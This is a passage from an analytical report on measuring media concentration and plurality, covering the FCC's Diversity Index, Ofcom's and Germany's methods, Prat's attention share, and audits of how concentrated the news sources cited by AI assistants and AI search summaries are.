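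An assistant that searches the web would be hard to classify under the court's reasoning. It gathers material and selects from it, as the majority expected of a media outlet. But if it answers a question about the city council by summarising the local newspaper, it does not add an independent source of local news.

### Limits that did not follow from the scores

The court's simplest objection was that the FCC's limits did not match the average number of points that, by the FCC's own published figures, each kind of merger would add to the index. This objection did not concern how the FCC calculated the index. The table gives the figures for areas with four to eight television stations.

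| Television stations in area | Newspaper and one station (allowed) | Newspaper, one station and half the permitted radio (allowed) | Newspaper and two stations (prohibited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 242 | 408 | – |
| 5 | 223 | 393 | 376 |
| 6 | 200 | 340 | 357 |
| 7 | 121 | 247 | 242 |
| 8 | 152 | 314 | 308 |

In areas with five, seven or eight stations, the FCC allowed the combination that did more damage by its own Diversity Index and prohibited the one that did less. The court's majority called this a "glaring inconsistency". It wrote as if the same were true for any number of stations, but in areas with six, the prohibited combination did more damage.

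The FCC explained that it believed the public gains most from the first station a newspaper buys, because the two can share reporting, and gains less from a second. Scirica accepted this. He also stressed that the FCC had never meant the index to be the rule. The agency had called the index "a blunt tool", said that it informed the agency's judgment without replacing it, and warned that nobody could use it to measure diversity in a particular town.

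The majority was unpersuaded because it found no basis for the limits other than the index. The benefits of a first station might explain why the FCC treated one station differently from two, but not why it treated a newspaper, a station and a group of radio stations (393 points) the same as a newspaper and a station (223 points).

Scirica's broader defence is harder to dismiss. He argued that a regulator has to draw lines somewhere, that no national rule will suit every town, and that the index at least showed the FCC's reasoning. The judges could compare 393 with 376 only because the FCC had published both numbers. If it had drawn the same lines on instinct, its inconsistency would have been much harder to show.

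The majority did not object in principle to an index based on the HHI. It agreed that the FCC could end the blanket ban and that the choice of threshold was mostly up to the FCC. It sent the limits back for the FCC to justify or change.

### An index that nobody had tested

Before adopting the rules, the FCC told the public only that it was considering "creating a new metric" and might give different types of outlet different weights. The public had no chance to comment on the formula. The court called this notice "questionable" and advised the FCC to publish any future metric for comment before relying on it.

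Adelstein had predicted that outsiders would find the order full of contradictions once they could read it, and criticism followed within weeks. In July 2003 the Consumer Federation of America's *Abracadabra! Hocus-Pocus! Making Media Market Power Disappear With the FCC's Diversity Index* (2003) called the index a "grotesque distortion" of the analysis economists routinely carry out. It predicted that the rules would let the overwhelming majority of American media markets become extremely concentrated. A press release later that month, the Consumer Federation of America and Consumers Union's *Consumer Groups Charge FCC Analysis Supporting Media Ownership Rules Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2003), attributed the flaws to the FCC's failure to use market shares. The criticism of the method was sound, and the court largely agreed with it. The prediction about concentration was never tested, because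 the court suspended the rules before anyone could see what companies would do under them.

Honig (2004), in *Why the FCC Avoids Broadcast Diversity Metrics*, objected to how the FCC developed the index. Honig ran the Minority Media and Telecommunications Council, which represented some of the groups suing the FCC, so this is an opponent's account. The council and sixteen other civil rights and religious organisations had asked the FCC to test any diversity index before using it, arguing that people's use of media is hard to predict. According to Honig, the FCC did not test the index, explain why it hadn't, or submit the index to peer review.

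Honig also complained that the index did not show how viewers and listeners benefit when diversity rises or suffer when it falls. A merger that adds 273 points may deprive a town of an important opposing view or make no noticeable difference, and the formula offers no way to tell which.

Honig doubted that governments should be in charge of such measurements, because an administration can stop collecting figures it dislikes. Honig's example was a federal agency that in 2001 stopped publishing its yearly report on minority ownership of broadcasting stations.

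Outside reviewers might at least have caught an arithmetic error in the FCC's release. The release included a worked example, "Anytown, USA", with 8 television stations, 26 radio stations and two daily newspapers, and gave it a score of 738. The example's table gives dailies 80.3% of the newspaper weight and weeklies 29.7%, which adds up to 110%. With the correct figure for dailies, 70.3%, Anytown scores about 675, which leaves it in the same category.

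A more important test would have been to record the positions that local news carried on a few disputed issues in high-scoring and low-scoring areas, and check whether news in the low-scoring areas included more positions. The FCC reported no such test, so the index depended on the old assumption that separate owners provide separate viewpoints.

### What happened afterwards

The FCC dropped the index in the next review of its rules instead of repairing it. In 2007 it adopted a case-by-case test for companies that wanted to own both a newspaper and a station. Approval depended partly on the size of the area and, for television stations, on how many independent media voices would remain, so the FCC was counting voices again. In 2011 the Third Circuit threw out this rule too. Broadcast Law Blog describes that part of the ruling as entirely procedural, because the judges considered how the FCC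 had adopted the rule and not whether it allowed too many mergers or too few.

In 2017 the FCC repealed its limits on common ownership of newspapers and broadcast stations, and of radio and television stations. The Third Circuit blocked the repeal in 2019 because the FCC had not properly considered how it would affect ownership by women and minorities. In April 2021, in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that the FCC had reasonably predicted this effect from the limited evidence it had, and that the law does not generally require agencies to conduct their own statistical studies.

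The FCC lost in 2004 when it relied on a detailed index whose errors anyone could point to, and won in 2021 when it relied on sparse data and its own judgment. The Diversity Index played no part in the 2021 case, and the legal questions were different. Even so, an agency that wanted to protect its rules on AI from legal challenge might take the two rulings as a reason not to publish a score at all, which would make it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes like those of 2003.

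### Four questions for an AI index

If a regulator or research group publishes a score for the concentration of viewpoints across AI assistants, the first question is who set the weights and from what data. A survey of which assistants people used last week will give more weight to those they try occasionally than a survey of which assistant they mainly rely on. Television's weight rose from 34% to 58% with a similar change of question, so the publisher should show the score under each set of weights. Developers also hold the most detailed usage records for each assistant. If the weights come from those records, the companies that the index covers will have supplied some of the data behind their own score.

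The HHI also depends on whether every model counts equally. If ten assistants each count for 10%, the HHI is 1,000. If one of them has 60% of use and the other nine share the rest evenly, weighting by use gives 3,778. If instead six of the ten run on the same model, and the researcher counts those six as a single source, equal counting gives 60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000. Equal counting is reasonable for finding out what a determined person could get by trying every assistant, but it is a poor guide to what most people receive.

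The FCC never checked whether its score tracked actual viewpoints. If two AI assistants are about to move to the same model, a researcher can run this check by asking each one about rent control a hundred times before the move and a hundred times after, and doing the same for several dozen other disputed questions. An index that treats the two assistants as merged will rise by hundreds of points. If the answers still contain the same range of positions in the same proportions, the index has risen because of a business arrangement even though views have not narrowed.

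Finally, any limits should follow from the score. The publisher can make this easier to check by writing down the threshold, and any other grounds for a decision, before calculating which companies exceed it. Other grounds are legitimate, and the FCC may even have been right that a newspaper's first station brings benefits. But a regulator that allows an arrangement scoring 393 points and forbids one scoring 376 should be able to name the other consideration and show that it applied it elsewhere.

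## Measuring attention and influence over opinion

The FCC's index gave equal weight to all outlets of one type, whatever the size of their audiences. Regulators in Britain and Germany instead weight news sources by how much people use them. The economist Andrea Prat has proposed a measure that also depends on what else each person reads and watches. An AI assistant's influence can look negligible on one of these measures and large on another.

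### Ofcom's share of references

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, advises ministers on whether a media merger would leave the public with too few independent voices. Its *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015) groups the evidence under availability, consumption and impact. Availability is the number of sources people could use, consumption is how many people use each source and how often, and impact is a source's ability to change minds. Ofcom has no direct measure of impact, so it relies on survey answers, mainly about how important a source is to people personally, but also about how much they trust it and whether it helps them make up their minds. It also considers qualitative factors, such as how much editorial control an owner has and whether a newsroom allows a range of opinions.

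Ofcom starts with what people consume, and its main measure across media is the *share of references*. A survey asks people which news sources they use and how often. Ofcom weights each mention by frequency, adds up each provider's mentions and divides by the total for all providers. Because the survey covers every medium, Ofcom doesn't need separate weights for television or newspapers, whereas the FCC had to derive such weights from Nielsen's figures.

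Ofcom used the measure in 2020, when the owner of the Daily Mail bought the company that published the *i* newspaper. The buyer's share of references rose from 3.57% to 3.63%. According to *Measuring media plurality*, a later review of its own methods, Ofcom advised against a fuller investigation, partly because the rise was so small and partly because it expected the *i* to remain a distinct voice.

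The measure's weakness is that it depends on people's memory. LSE's *Ofcom's plurality framework* (2015) noted that it had been criticised for relying on what people say they do, and Ofcom calls it imperfect and checks it against the industry's audience figures. Ofcom has since confirmed the problem with data from tracking software, which showed that more people visit news websites than say they do.

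### Brands and suppliers

Ofcom adds up news consumption both by the brand people see (the retail level) and by the company that produces the news (the wholesale level). A newspaper that writes its own articles is the same company at both levels. Ofcom's example of a difference was commercial radio, where stations broadcast Sky News Radio's bulletins under their own names.

Assistants that run on the same model resemble those stations. Suppose four assistants have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of all references to assistants, and the last three share a model. The most popular assistant leads at the retail level with 40%, but the model behind the other three has 60% at the wholesale level. The survey would count a person who consults two of those three as comparing sources, although both answers come from the same model.

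Ofcom's rule for borderline cases could hide how many assistants rely on the same model. RadioCentre, which represents commercial radio, objected that stations play their own editorial role even when Sky makes the bulletins. Ofcom responded that a retailer that uses an outside supplier but also produces its own content counts as the wholesale provider. Many companies that run an assistant on another company's model could make a similar claim, since they write their own instructions for it, set filters and decide what it can search. Until someone has tested how much those additions change the views in the answers, it is safer to publish figures for both model suppliers and assistants than to rely on Ofcom's definition.

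### Why Ofcom set no limit

Ofcom advised against capping any company's share of the news market, arguing that an absolute limit leaves no room for context, such as whether a struggling news business can survive. It also said that deciding how much plurality is sufficient requires subjective judgment, on which Parliament might give guidance. It dropped the HHI from the framework after consultation for similar reasons, since looking at the shares themselves was simpler and less mechanical. In *Ofcom's plurality framework*, the Media Reform Coalition called for clear thresholds that would trigger specific remedies, partly because it feared that powerful media groups would otherwise capture policymakers.

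A 2017 merger review shows how a regulator can act without a cap. Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox wanted to buy the whole of the broadcaster Sky, while his News Corp already owned *The Times* and *The Sun*. Prat describes the case in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds, Britain's competition authority used Ofcom's survey to assess it. The survey gave Sky about 6% of news consumption and News Corp about 3%. Together they would have had about 10%, ranking third behind the BBC and ITN. The authority concluded that the deal might harm the public interest and recommended allowing it only if Fox sold Sky News. The deal never went through. A cap could not have blocked it without also applying to the BBC, which had a larger share but whose funding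 and governance oblige it to be impartial.

The same flexibility would let a regulator be more lenient with an assistant that routinely presents several positions than with one that recommends a single position. But it would first have to examine the answers, because the share of references is the same for both assistants.

### Germany's 30% rule

Under the broadcasting treaty between the German states, a company is presumed to have dominant power over opinion if its channels attract 30% of national television viewing over a year, but it can try to prove otherwise. The presumption can also apply from 25% if the company dominates a related media market, or if its television and other media together give it as much influence as a 30% television share would. For the 25% test, the company may deduct two percentage points from its share if it carries regional programmes, and three more if it also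 gives airtime to independent producers.

The law therefore requires someone to convert the influence of newspapers and websites into an equivalent share of television viewing. KEK, the commission that monitors media concentration, had to do this when the publisher Axel Springer, which owned the mass-market tabloid *Bild*, tried to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. ProSiebenSat.1 had 22.06% of viewing, below both thresholds, but KEK decided that it could find dominance even when the presumptions did not apply. It refused the takeover in January 2006 based on the following calculation, which TNS Infratest's *Beurteilung der Rechenmethode der KEK zur Bestimmung von Meinungsmacht* (2006) describes.

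| Medium | Combined share | KEK's weight | Television equivalent, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 22.06% | 1 | 22 |
| Daily newspapers | 26% | 2/3 | 17 |
| Television listings magazines | 29% | 1/7 | 4 |
| Other magazines | 8.16% | 1/10 | 1 |
| Online | 5.7% | 1/2 | 3 |
| Radio | 1% | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 47 |
| After the five-point deduction | | | 42 |

KEK took its criteria for the weights from the Federal Constitutional Court, which had emphasized a medium's suggestive power, its reach and how up to date it is. Television combines text, pictures and sound, so KEK gave every other medium less weight. The criteria support ranking television first, but they don't justify giving newspapers two-thirds of television's weight rather than, say, half.

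In a critique for the Bavarian media regulator, the market research firm TNS Infratest objected that KEK's shares could add up to more than 100%. With Springer at 42% and the other broadcasters at 77.94% of viewing, the total was already about 120%. The firm guessed that counting every media company would take it past 250%.

Dieter Dörr, who chaired KEK at the time, defended the decision in a chapter of Fechner's *Crossmediale Fusionen und Meinungsvielfalt* (2007). He said KEK had estimated what television share would carry the same influence as Springer's newspapers, about 17%, and had not simply added shares together. On that reading, the total doesn't have to be 100%, because the figures are equivalents and not parts of a single market. Dörr conceded that the weights were debatable, and said this was why the law left them to independent experts.

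That answers the complaint about totals, but another of TNS Infratest's objections is harder to answer. KEK treated listings magazines and other magazines as separate markets, and together they contributed about 5 points. If KEK had treated them as one market, Springer's share would have been 11.81%, which contributes only 1.2 to 1.7 points at weights between 1/10 and 1/7. The result therefore depends on whether magazines count as one market or two. It would similarly depend on whether an official put assistants, search engines and social media into one market or three.

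The firm suggested weighting media by the time people spend on them, as German law already does for television channels. In 2005 the average person spent 220 minutes a day on television and 28 on newspapers. Newspapers would therefore count about an eighth as much as television, and Springer's newspapers would add 3 points instead of 17. If KEK had used minutes for every medium and treated magazines as one market, the total would have been about 28 before the deduction and 23 after it, both under 30.

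The courts eventually sided with Springer. Raab's *Federal Administrative Court Finds Axel Springer's Takeover of ProSiebenSat.1 Acceptable* (2014) reports that Germany's highest administrative court applied the five-point deduction to the television share first, which left about 17%. This was too far below 25% for Springer's other media to make up the difference. The decision came eight years after the refusal and made later reviews much harder. According to Mainzer Medieninstitut's *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende?* (2014), the judges set a usual minimum of 20% after deductions, which in practice exempts most companies with less than 25% of viewing. KEK's chair wrote in its *19. Jahresbericht* that no large German television group now reaches the level at which the commission may consider other media. Amazon or Netflix could merge with one of them without a KEK review.

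An assistant has no television audience, so this test would never apply to it, however many people used it for news. KEK wants the law changed. *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025) summarises KEK's July 2025 report, which found that rules centred on scheduled television no longer fit how people get news. KEK expects AI to increase concentration, because AI depends on large quantities of data and a few platform companies control access to them. It sees the European Media Freedom Act, which has its own provisions on media mergers, as an opportunity for wider reform. The German states would have to make the changes, and they would still need some way to compare an assistant with a television channel. None of KEK's three criteria covers a source that answers follow-up questions and adapts to the person asking, so they offer little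 help with that comparison.

### Prat's attention share

Prat avoids conversion between media by starting with individual people. If person i spends hᵢₛ hours a week on news from source s, and Hᵢ hours on news from all sources, then the source has a fraction aᵢₛ = hᵢₛ ÷ Hᵢ of that person's attention. Its *attention share* is the average of this fraction over all N people:

attention share of s = (a₁ₛ + a₂ₛ + … + a_Nₛ) ÷ N

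In Prat's example, a country has 20 million people. Ten million watch only TV1, five million watch TV2 and read a newspaper, and five million watch TV2 and use three other sources. Everyone spends an hour a week on each source they use. TV1 and TV2 each have ten million viewers and a quarter of all the hours, so they score the same on the usual measures. But TV1's attention share is 50% and TV2's is 18.75%, because TV1's viewers use no other source.

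Prat chose this measure to calculate the most a media owner could influence an election, because nobody can observe how voters would respond to an attempt at manipulation that hasn't happened yet. In *Media Power* (Prat, 2015), he therefore makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The owner wants one candidate to win whatever the facts are, and doesn't care about profit or reputation. Voters don't suspect the owner or switch to other sources.

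In the simplest version, each voter remembers a single news item, drawn at random from the sources that person follows. Suppose the owner's outlets have a 25% attention share, and that with honest reporting the better candidate would win by 67% to 33%. A quarter of voters now remember an item from the owner's outlets, and all of those items favour the worse candidate. The other three-quarters still split two to one, which gives the better candidate 0.75 × 2/3 = 50% of the vote. The owner has turned a 33-point defeat into a tie. In general, an owner with attention share a can overturn a margin of

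a ÷ (1 − a)

At 50% the formula gives 100 points, which means that TV1's owner could get anyone elected.

Prat calculated that News Corp could overturn a 22-point margin in the United States in 2012, enough to swing almost any presidential election. This figure is an upper bound and probably far above the real one. When Prat recalibrated the model using an earlier study of Fox News's effect on voting, 91% of voters were immune to manipulation and News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. The order of the companies hardly changed, so the index is more reliable for ranking companies than for estimating how many votes they could change.

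Kennedy and Prat (2019) later calculated attention shares for 36 countries, and Columbia Business School's *Who controls votes* reports that at least one organisation in every country had a share of 8% or more. If a quarter of voters followed whatever their sources told them, such an organisation could move 2% of the vote. The survey didn't measure how long people spent on each source, so the calculation divides each person's attention equally among the sources they used.

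In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat also supports a compromise between Ofcom's discretion and Germany's fixed threshold. If a merger took a company past a set share of attention, regulators would review the merger's effect on plurality and could still approve it.

### One source or one of five

Suppose Anna gets all her news from an AI assistant, and Ben uses the same assistant and four other sources, all equally often. If each lists their sources, the two lists have six entries in total, and two of them are the assistant, so its share of references is 2 ÷ 6 = 33%. It has all of Anna's attention and a fifth of Ben's, so its attention share is (100% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 60%.

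The gap widens if Ben follows the news more closely than Anna. If she asks the assistant for news once a week and he uses each of his five sources daily, the assistant gets 8 of their 36 weekly references, or 22%, but its attention share is still 60%. Attention share counts Anna's one question as heavily as Ben's 35 visits because she has as many votes as he does. Ofcom has developed its own version of Prat's measure, calculated from the same survey, and proposed using the two side by side. Ofcom can also calculate attention shares for particular groups, which helps to find the people who rely almost entirely on one provider.

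People who use assistants for news now seem to be more like Ben. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents to its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 18% among the most intensive news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. It is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

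These habits affect the two measures differently. Suppose that in a population of 100 people, 90 use three news sources each and no assistant, while the other 10 use an assistant and five other sources. If everyone uses each of their sources equally often, the assistant has 10 of 330 references, or 3%, and an attention share of 1.7%. If those 10 people then give up their other sources, the assistant's share of references rises only to 3.6%, but its attention share rises to 10%. The number of people using the assistant stays the same, so a regulator tracking only references or weekly users would see little sign that a tenth of the population had come to depend on one source.

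As with the FCC's weights, much depends on the survey question. In the Reuters Institute's figures, AI counts for ten times as much if the researcher measures weekly use instead of main source. Pew Research Center's *New AI chatbot compiles news only from sources rated as reliable* cites a 2025 survey in which 2% of US adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the audience is 2%, 9% or 25% of adults depending on the cut-off. Frequency weights, like those in Ofcom's method, make better use of such answers than a cut-off, but the researcher still has to decide how much weight "rarely" gets relative to "often".

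### Use that surveys miss

A tenant who asks an assistant whether rent caps discourage building may not think of this as getting news, so may not mention it in a news survey. Such surveys could therefore miss a lot of relevant use. The Reuters Institute reports that 34% of people in six countries used generative AI weekly in 2025, while 7% in its broader survey used chatbots for news. Many of the other uses will have had nothing to do with public affairs, but some certainly did. A better survey would ask where people last looked for information about a political or social issue, and let them name any source.

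People are also unsure which source to credit. In Ofcom's example, someone who reads a BBC article in Apple News, an app that collects stories from many publishers, might report using the BBC, Apple News or both. Ofcom said in its 2015 framework that it would measure such intermediaries separately, but it admitted in a later review that the share of references still treats them and publishers as if they did the same job. The Media Reform Coalition had warned that including intermediaries risked double counting.

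Ofcom proposes asking people separately whose news they read and which services they use to reach it. This works for Apple News, which shows the BBC's own article, but an assistant that summarises the article also determines the wording and what is left out. Recording the BBC as the publisher and the assistant as the route would miss this influence, while recording the assistant as the publisher would ignore the BBC's reporting. A researcher could record the BBC's role as reporter and the assistant's role as summariser in separate tables, since adding them together would count the same reading twice. Publishers' shares of the citations in AI answers could then help to fill in the table for reporting.

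The use of AI summaries in search results is even harder to measure, because people may not notice that they have used AI. The Reuters Institute's 10% figure covers only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Google puts AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, above its search results in every country the institute surveyed except France. It restricts them for breaking news, but they appear for background questions about the news. Someone who searches for the arguments about rent control may read an AI answer and say in a survey that they used Google.

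Tracking software only partly solves these problems. Ofcom has data from a panel of about 10,000 people who agreed to let software record their online activity. The data show when someone opened an intermediary's site and how long they stayed, but not which articles they read. They would also show that someone spent an hour with an assistant, but not whether they asked about an election or a recipe. Recording everything on people's screens would capture these details, but Ofcom considers this too expensive to do routinely on a large scale. A regulator that wants reliable weights will probably need powers to obtain the developers' records.

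### Capacity to influence

Even perfect records of use would measure only the capacity to influence people, not what an assistant tells them. In *Can we measure media power?*, Prat describes the index as a measure of potential influence. Owners don't always use that potential. Prat reviews research showing sudden changes in Italian state television when Silvio Berlusconi came to power, but also a study of American newspapers in which the owner's identity had no significant effect on their slant.

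Prat's model assumes an owner who sets out to win an election. An assistant's answers could narrow without any such plan, for instance because of how developers trained it. The formula still gives an upper limit, since it depends on how many remembered items favour one side, not on why they do.

A more serious problem is that models from separate companies may favour the same position. Prat's method can account for this by treating like-minded owners as one and adding their attention shares, but Prat does not do this calculation because deciding which owners are like-minded is difficult and subjective. Deciding this is easier for assistants, since a researcher can put the same questions to all of them and compare the positions they recommend. Suppose three assistants have attention shares of 5%, 3% and 2%. The largest alone could overturn a margin of about 5 points, and all three together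 could overturn about 11 points if they favour the same side. If they favour different sides, their effects partly cancel out and the 11-point figure is too high.

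## How concentrated the sources of AI answers are

Surveys can show how much people rely on an assistant, but not where the assistant gets its material. Many assistants cite the web pages they draw on, so researchers have begun to calculate HHIs from counts of these citations or of the visits that result from them. The scores range from below 200 to about 2,000. Much of that range comes from what each researcher decided to count, though assistants also differ in how they choose sources.

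### One brand with a third of the news citations

*AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found that the most-cited brand received on average 34% of an AI tool's citations of journalism. IPPR tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025, using 100 random news queries that the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated on subjects from politics to sport. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of them. IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links, leaving out those at the bottom of an answer that may not have fed into it.

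The shares for each tool come from *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026), and the proportions of answers come from IPPR's press release *Revealed* (2026). The last column is the square of the brand's share of news citations, which is its contribution to the HHI.

| Tool | Most-cited brand | Share of news citations | Answers that cite it | Points from this brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
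| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 53% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% | 961 |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 58% | 729 |

On average, the leading brand had four times as many links as the second. A tool that matched both averages, with 34% of links for the first brand and 8.5% for the second, would have an HHI of about 1,230 to 1,700, mostly from the leading brand. The exact figure would depend on how the other brands shared the remaining links.

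The leading brand also varies between tools. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC. If each tool supplied the same number of news citations, the BBC would have 18% of the citations across all four and the Guardian at least 16%. No brand would have the 27% to 41% that the leader has on each tool alone. For the most-cited brands, IPPR's figures therefore suggest narrow sourcing within each tool but not much convergence between tools.

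IPPR calls this a small-scale experiment and warns that the sources a tool cites can change overnight. The queries are also a weak guide to what people see, because a model generated them and each counts equally, regardless of how many people would ask it.

### Appearing in an answer

The two percentage columns rank the tools differently. ChatGPT depends most on its leading brand by the proportion of answers that cite the brand, but least by the brand's share of citations. An outlet's share is its citations divided by all citations, so the shares add up to 100%. The proportions of answers can add up to more than 100%, because one answer can cite several outlets. ChatGPT probably cites more outlets per answer than Perplexity does, so the Guardian can appear in 58% of ChatGPT's answers but receive only 27% of ChatGPT's news citations.

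The HHI has to be calculated from outlets' shares of citations, not their appearance rates. Squaring the Guardian's appearance rate of 58% would give 3,364 points for that outlet alone, more than four times its actual contribution. If the tool cited only three outlets, equally often and in every answer, squaring their appearance rates would give 30,000, three times the highest possible HHI. The correct score would be 3,333.

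Appearance rates are still worth publishing because they estimate how likely a given outlet is to appear in the answer to a single question. IPPR found that the *Telegraph* appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. These four rates are more useful than an HHI for checking whether right-wing views are missing, because an HHI stays the same if two outlets swap shares.

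### The denominator problem

A brand with 34% of news citations contributes 1,156 points to an index of news sources, which squares each source's percentage share. If news made up half of everything the tool cited, the same brand would have 17% of all citations and contribute only 289 points to an index of all sources. Journalism made up 40% of citations in IPPR's data. On that basis, the average leading brand has 13.6% of all citations and contributes 185 points.

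Counting every citation also brings in other kinds of source, and the researcher has to decide how to group them. Government websites received 23% of the citations in IPPR's test. Counted as a single source, they would contribute 529 points, nearly three times as many as the leading news brand. If they were treated as 23 separate bodies with 1% each, they would contribute 23 points in total.

A Swiss audit shows that a source's measured concentration is higher when only citations of Swiss media are counted. In July 2025, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, put 84 news questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity. They asked each question repeatedly in German and French, for a total of 1,176 prompts, and collected 5,313 citations. The site of the German-language public broadcaster, srf.ch, had 14.8% of ChatGPT's citations of Swiss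 media, which adds 219 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But Swiss media made up only 15.3% of everything ChatGPT cited, so srf.ch had about 2.3% of all citations, which adds 5 points.

Vogler and colleagues published the shares of the twenty most-cited Swiss outlets but did not calculate an HHI. Squaring and adding these shares gives an HHI of about 760 for ChatGPT and 930 for Perplexity, so Perplexity looks more concentrated. But the public broadcaster SRG runs srf.ch, swissinfo.ch and rts.ch, which together have about 32% of the Swiss citations on each assistant. Counting them as one source raises the scores to about 1,360 and 1,380, which nearly eliminates the difference. Private groups own several of the other titles, so a full count by owner would give even higher scores.

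The researchers concluded that the range of Swiss media cited was fairly wide. But an index limited to Swiss outlets doesn't measure another kind of narrowing, the replacement of local sources by foreign ones. For questions specifically about Switzerland, Swiss media received 36.7% of ChatGPT's citations and foreign media 29.2%. British sources alone, mostly the news agency Reuters, accounted for 16.6%, even though none of the questions were in English.

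The best denominator depends on the purpose. A regulator that wants to know which newsrooms AI answers cite most should count only news citations. Someone studying the arguments people see about rent control should count all citations, since a housing ministry or a landlords' association may supply more of those arguments than any newspaper. Publishing both scores, along with the share of citations that go to news, would let readers convert any single brand's figure from one measure to the other.

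### Comparisons with search and older media

*Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, by the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, calculates HHIs for IPPR's four AI tools from the shares of their ten most-cited brands. It compares them with scores that he and Richard Fletcher calculated from British data for 2017. Those scores covered television viewing, newspaper circulation, and online news that people reached directly, through search engines, through aggregators and through social media. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these.

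Nielsen cautions that the data are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from software that tracked real people, whereas IPPR typed prompts. This difference may explain part of the gap. If one person reads only the *Mail* and another only the *Guardian*, their pooled reading looks varied because their habits differ. IPPR turned off personalisation, so its results could not reflect differences between users' habits.

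Nielsen also mentions research by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch that used a somewhat different method in France. Nielsen reports that their results were around 2,000 points and treats that as the threshold for a highly concentrated market, although regulators set such thresholds for mergers, not citations.

A fairer comparison gives both kinds of service the same request at the same time. Minici, Consonni and colleagues did this in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025). Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics and collected the top Google News results for the same topics.

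| Service | Different outlets per topic |
|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 |

The gap between Gemini and Google News was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gaps were too large for that. The researchers repeated the test with descriptions of the reader's age, sex, wealth and politics, and the results did not change significantly. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures describe the assistants of early 2025 rather than the ones people use now.

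Minici and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how unevenly each service divided its results among the outlets it showed. A Gini of 0 means every outlet appears equally often, and values near 1 mean a few outlets account for almost all the results. Only GPT-4o mini's results were significantly more uneven than those of Google News. The Gini index is a poor substitute for the HHI here because it ignores how many outlets there are. A model that cited only two outlets, equally often, would have a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 5,000.

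Minici and colleagues infer from the lower counts that people may encounter fewer viewpoints, reasoning that "each outlet typically represents a distinct editorial perspective". Their audit did not test this assumption, which is much the same as the one the FCC relied on in 2003.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports the largest comparison with ordinary search. The researchers ran more than 11,000 real search queries through Google, simulating searches from 243 countries, and compared the links in AI Overviews with those in the ordinary results. AI Overviews linked significantly more often to the 1,000 most popular websites and less often to smaller ones. However, about 23% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the list the researchers used of the top million sites, compared with 21% of those in ordinary results. If the two totals cover comparable queries, the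 smallest sites were slightly better represented in AI Overviews.

Aral and colleagues also report that AI Overviews had lower "response variety" than ordinary search in every category of query. They measured variety as the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, using the sentences or bullet points of each AI Overview and, for ordinary search, the short extracts that Google shows from each site. Sentences from one continuous text will usually resemble one another more than extracts from ten separate pages do, even if the text sets out both sides of an argument, so the result is weak evidence about the range of viewpoints.

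### Counting visits

Citations show which sources an assistant presents to users, but users follow few of the links. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. This matters to publishers because their income depends on visits to their sites.

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, used monthly estimates from SEMrush, a web analytics company, to calculate an HHI for the visits that each AI platform sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. The platforms' HHIs ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, compared with 57 for visits from unpaid search results.

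The effective number of sites is 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. The choice of measure again matters. The largest fifth of the sites received roughly 95% of the visits from search and from every AI platform, so a researcher who measured only that share would have found no difference.

All of these HHIs are far below those for IPPR's citations, for at least three reasons. The first is that the shares are calculated across all 8,082 sites, which include academic journals, campaign groups and foundations. Journals received 10% to 16% of the visits from AI platforms, compared with 1.7% of those from search. Newspapers received only 6% to 13%, compared with 23.6% from search. A newspaper with a third of all the visits to newspapers would therefore have at most about 4% of an AI platform's total, which would add about 19 points to the HHI.

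Visits also follow a different pattern from citations. A reader may have no reason to open a BBC article that the answer summarises completely, but may click on a link to a research paper because the answer covers it only briefly. IPPR would count one citation in each case.

The figures from Zhou and colleagues combine a year of questions on every subject. If an assistant answers 100 different questions and takes each answer entirely from a different site, the HHI for all the answers together is 100, although each user sees only one source per question. A platform can therefore have a low overall score even when the sources for each question are extremely concentrated, so an audit of what individual users see also needs scores for individual questions.

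Changing the denominator can reverse the comparison between AI and search. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that visits to websites in general were less concentrated after queries to language models than after searches, with lower HHIs. Both results can be right. Many people type the name of a very large site into a search engine to get there, which would make search look concentrated across the whole web. Most such sites are not news outlets, so they would not affect an index limited to news and media. Gholami and colleagues also report that people who used only a language model in a session explored less than those who combined it with search.

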